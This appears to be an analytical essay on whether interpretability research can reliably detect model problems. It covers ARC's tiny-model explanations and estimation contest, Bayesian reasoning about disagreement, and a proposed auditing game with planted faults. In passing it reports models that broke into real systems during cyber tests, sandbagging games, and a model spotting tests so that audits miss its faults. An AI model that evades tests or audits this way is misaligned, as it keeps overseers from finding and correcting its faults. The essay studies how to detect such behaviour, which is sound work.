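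The rate of missed problems is the hardest number to obtain. After discovering three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cyber tests, Anthropic found a fourth that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff noticed it while assembling transcripts to share with METR (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. These searches looked for visible actions, which leave a record. Searching again cannot show a company how many hidden motives it has missed, because a motive that has not yet led to any action leaves no such record.

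Developers could estimate how many problems a model has in the way ecologists estimate the size of an animal population, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If behavioural tests found 20 problems, internal checks found 10, and 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 10 / 5 = 40, of which the two methods together had found 25. The estimate assumes that the methods miss problems independently. If the model can detect when it is being tested and nobody can label its features correctly, both methods would miss the same problems, and the true total would be higher than 40.

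## Which results would change minds

Some people have already changed their minds because of a result. Cammarata stopped believing that superposition was the main explanation for unreadable neurons after he retrained InceptionV1. Nanda's team gave SAEs a lower priority after its probes did worse on unfamiliar data than the team had predicted. Fewer people have said in advance what would change their minds, and readers have to infer it from the others' arguments.

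### Stated and unstated conditions

Google DeepMind has come close to saying what would change its mind. The team expects simple methods to win most of the time, but it would welcome a complex method from ambitious researchers that "verifiably works" on an important proxy task. It also says very complex methods are often impractical on frontier models, so the task would have to account for scale. A circuit that beat prompting and probes at catching lies in a current model would be enough, though one that caught lies only in GPT-2 probably would not.

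Hendrycks and Hiscott write in AI Frontiers that the attention the field receives "should be helped or harmed by its track record", so in principle a better record would change their minds. They don't name a specific result that would do so, and they would probably want several lasting findings. They also suspect that the field attracts people with a taste for neat explanations. If that is right, researchers' excitement about a result is poor evidence of progress, because a neat explanation would excite them whether or not it led anywhere.

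Early results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, made one skeptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* slightly more optimistic. They stayed skeptical because existing work explained so little of models' performance. This suggests that an explanation that preserved most of a large model's performance would be strong evidence of progress to them.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao hopes for an interpretable GPT-1 but does not say what would make him give up. Producing one would make it much harder to argue that language models have no usable explanation, though skeptics could reply that GPT-1 is tiny by current standards. If scores on the strictest tests were still zero after many more years of work, Gao would, by his own argument, have a reason to be less hopeful.

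Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, asks for advance predictions of thoughts unlike human ones. The Dallas example would not qualify because a person answering the same question would also think of Texas, so a researcher could guess that step without looking inside the model. To meet his demand, researchers would have to find an idea in a model that no person would have guessed and correctly predict what the model will do because of it.

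### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a target far smaller than GPT-1. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC trained each one on a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It failed to reach that understanding of the next largest model it studied in depth, which has 432 parameters, about 270,000 times fewer than GPT-1.

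ARC counts something as an explanation only if it yields an estimate of the model's accuracy, calculated from the weights without running the model on examples. The rival method, sampling, runs the model on random inputs and counts the right answers. A good explanation should come at least as close to the true accuracy as sampling does for the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* says ARC chose this kind of goal because it is more concrete than its earlier ones and closer to useful applications.

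The ten-parameter model shows what such an explanation looks like. It reads two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has to pick the smaller, which is the second-largest of two. After studying it, ARC built a perfect version by hand with two neurons:

- One neuron ends up holding *b* − *a*, or zero if that is negative.
- The other ends up holding *a* − *b*, or zero if that is negative.

The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the reverse. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons' values are 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the model picks the 3. The same reasoning covers every pair of different numbers, so there is no need to test individual pairs.

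The trained model uses nearly the same solution. For some inputs, it gives the two numbers slightly unequal weight, differing by about one part in 2,048, so it can go wrong when the numbers are almost equal. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

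ARC also has a test for full understanding, which measures the surprise in an explanation in bits. A yes-or-no check that could as easily have gone the other way counts as one bit. Understanding is full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model, and a higher total means some coincidences remain unexplained. The explanation of the trained ten-parameter model uses 14 checks on the signs and sizes of weights, four comparisons, and two near-equalities worth 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks this model plausibly passes.

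This analysis went through the possible kinds of input one by one. The number of kinds grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC looked for features instead in the 432-parameter model, which has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It found a neuron that holds the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest, and others that each hold the largest number when a different one is excluded. These are useful because, when the largest number is excluded, the largest one left is the second-largest overall.

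ARC could describe five neurons this way and used the idea to build a 22-neuron model that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model are densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those in the handmade one. Other researchers in the field might count a working algorithm and clear descriptions of a third of the neurons as a success. ARC calls its explanation incomplete because nobody can use it to calculate the 95.3%.

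ARC says the collection of small models could either help researchers learn to explain such models or show how hard the problem is. If models with a few hundred parameters became easy to explain, ambitious researchers would have more reason for hope, though they would still need to show that the method scales. Continued failure would be awkward for them, because language models can easily do these tasks.

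### Attempts since January

Readers began analyzing the 432-parameter model in the comments on ARC's post. They found that four of its neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. They also found that the model encodes positions along a spiral, and that ablating almost any neuron greatly reduces its accuracy. One commenter replied that this seemed close to an answer, but asked for an estimate of the model's accuracy based on patterns deduced from the weights rather than observed.

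In late May, ARC still described the problem as challenging "even for tiny models". It had gone back to a simpler case, networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* beats sampling on wide networks of this kind by passing an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of particular inputs. The method breaks down as networks get deeper.

To improve on it, ARC and the contest host AIcrowd offered $150,000 in prizes. Entrants receive a random network's weights and a fixed amount of computation, and estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling.

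For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. This makes sense if the aim is to improve those methods, but a win for them in the second phase would be weaker evidence than a win in the first. The first phase is not strong evidence against ARC either, since the best entry in a short contest may be far from the best possible method.

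### Why shared results may not bring people together

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's confidence. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the field can succeed) / (chance of the result if it cannot)

Suppose an optimist is 80% confident that the field can succeed and a skeptic is 20% confident. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. A result that is twice as likely if the field can succeed doubles both odds, to 8 to 1 and 1 to 2, or 89% and 33%. Both are now more confident, but they are still 56 points apart. Five independent results of this strength would take them to 99% and 89%.

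That assumes they agree on the ratio. If they don't, the same result can push them further apart.

| Optimist's ratio | Skeptic's ratio | Optimist after | Skeptic after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 89% | 33% | 56 points |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 2 | 1 | 89% | 20% | 69 points |
| 2 | ½ | 89% | 11% | 78 points |

In the last row, the skeptic thinks the result is more likely if the field cannot succeed. This could be reasonable if, for example, a team announced a useful tool and two years later had published only another demonstration.

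Much of the dispute about interpretability is over how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if networks had become easier to understand than if they hadn't. For example, one researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history, while Potts considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. They disagreed about how likely someone would be to write it if networks were as hard to understand as before.

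The ratio depends heavily on how researchers chose what to report. Suppose a team tries to explain 100 prompts, and each has a 5% chance of giving a convincing story by luck. The chance of at least one such story is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. An impressive example is then almost as likely if the field will fail as if it will succeed, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. A success rate on prompts chosen in advance would be much better evidence. This is why random-weight controls and blind tests matter to people who are undecided.

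Even people who agree on how well the evidence fits each possibility can be unsure what to conclude from it. In one online discussion, a participant took all the data so far as a good sign, while accepting that they fitted two possibilities equally well. Interpretability might scale up until researchers could use it to tell whether a future model was deceiving people, or it might work on easy problems and fail on hard ones.

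People who were won over by early interpretability results and people who are unmoved by later ones may be reasoning in the same way. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that interpretability fails even on easy problems, 40% that it works only on easy ones, and 20% that it works on hard ones too. A convincing success on an easy problem rules out the first possibility and raises the chance that interpretability works on hard problems from 20% to 33%. A second easy success doesn't change these odds, because both remaining possibilities predict it.

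### Forecasts

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, estimates in *Returning to ARC* that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently.

The forecast depends on two claims. Christiano thinks the first, that every surprising behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which developers already do through training. He calls the project "falsifiable" and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC's failure would also be evidence against ambitious mechanistic interpretability, since Christiano considers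 the two approaches similar and ARC's significantly more likely to work.

His 10% is lower than the skeptic's 20% in the example above, yet he passed up other work to lead the project. He estimates that ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and considers that an exceptional return for a small organisation. Even people who accept the 10% could disagree about whether the money is better spent elsewhere.

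ARC's success would not satisfy everyone, either. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because it wants an algorithm to find the explanations and use them to make predictions. Such an algorithm could give Amodei the warning system he wants without giving Gao an explanation that a person can understand.

### A test of the 2027 goal

Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but nobody can clearly show that the goal has been missed until someone defines "reliably", "most" and "model problems". The organisers of an auditing game could define these terms, provided they did so before anyone saw a result.

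Several groups outside Anthropic would plant 40 different faults in models and give sealed descriptions of them to the scorer. They should introduce many of the faults during the models' original training, where activation oracles did worst in earlier experiments. This is expensive, so most of the models would have to be small, but at least a few should be close to the frontier.

If "most" means more than half, a reasonable pass mark is 26 of the 40 faults. A method that detects only half of all faults would reach it by luck about 4% of the time, while one that detects three quarters would pass about 95% of the time. If "reliably detect most" means detecting at least 90% of faults, the auditors would have to find all 40 to support that claim with 95% confidence.

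**False alarms.** The auditors would also examine 40 sound models, mixed in with the others. Some should have harmless oddities, like the padded model that fooled the auditors in the UK sandbagging game. Two or fewer false alarms would give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below about 15%. The auditors would submit only one diagnosis for each model.

A second team would have the same AI agents, time and computation as the team using tools that look inside the model, but only tools that work from outside it. A third team could search the training data. Suppose 12 faults are found by only one of the first two teams, and the team with internal tools finds ten of them. If the two sets of tools were equally good, that team would find ten or more of the 12 only about 2% of the time.

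An audit could be scored the way ARC's contest is. AIcrowd runs one final entry from each team on networks that no entrant has seen, so nobody can tailor a method to those networks. In an audit, an organisation such as METR or AISI could hold the answers and publish every result, without giving the company a veto.

The scorer should also ask for probabilities. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes a benchmark open to any method, with a scoring rule that rewards people for stating their true confidence. The rules of the sandbagging game may have rewarded people for misstating theirs. The benchmark also tests methods in four increasingly difficult settings, including transfer to another model. In a pilot on a small Gemma model, a linear probe did no better than chance on unfamiliar data, while predictions from the model's behaviour remained accurate.

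Planted faults may still be unlike natural ones, so the test also needs to cover natural faults. Before a company releases a model, the internal and outside teams could each submit a sealed list of the problems they expect. Six months later, the scorer would check both lists against the problems that users and researchers had reported. This would miss any fault that nobody had noticed by then.

### Which outcome should move whom

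Suppose, for illustration, that both people agree the internal team has a 60% chance of passing and beating the baselines if the field can succeed, and a 10% chance if it cannot.

| | Before | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| Skeptic | 20% | 60% | 10% |

A pass would move the skeptic by 40 points, but a failure would move the optimist by only 16, because a field that will eventually succeed could easily fail a test as early as 2027. Optimists who expect success by 2027 should raise the 60% figure, and a failure should then move them more.

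None of the people in this dispute has agreed to such a test, so how each outcome should change their views is an inference from their arguments. A clear pass should change Hendrycks's and Hiscott's views most, unless the successful tools were closer to representation engineering than to circuit analysis. Nanda's team should then use the successful tools, however complex they are.

If the internal team passed but the outside team found just as many faults, Anthropic could say it had met its goal as worded, but pragmatists would have no reason to change their methods. A failure on the planted faults should make Amodei less confident of an "MRI for AI" by 2035, especially if the internal tools also added nothing to the outside ones. It should hardly affect Gao, who set no date and should care more about whether anyone can explain the 432-parameter model.

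The most troubling outcome for people who rely on auditing games would be if auditors passed the test on planted faults but then left most of the natural ones off their sealed lists. That would suggest that the games had measured how well auditors find the traces left by planting a fault.
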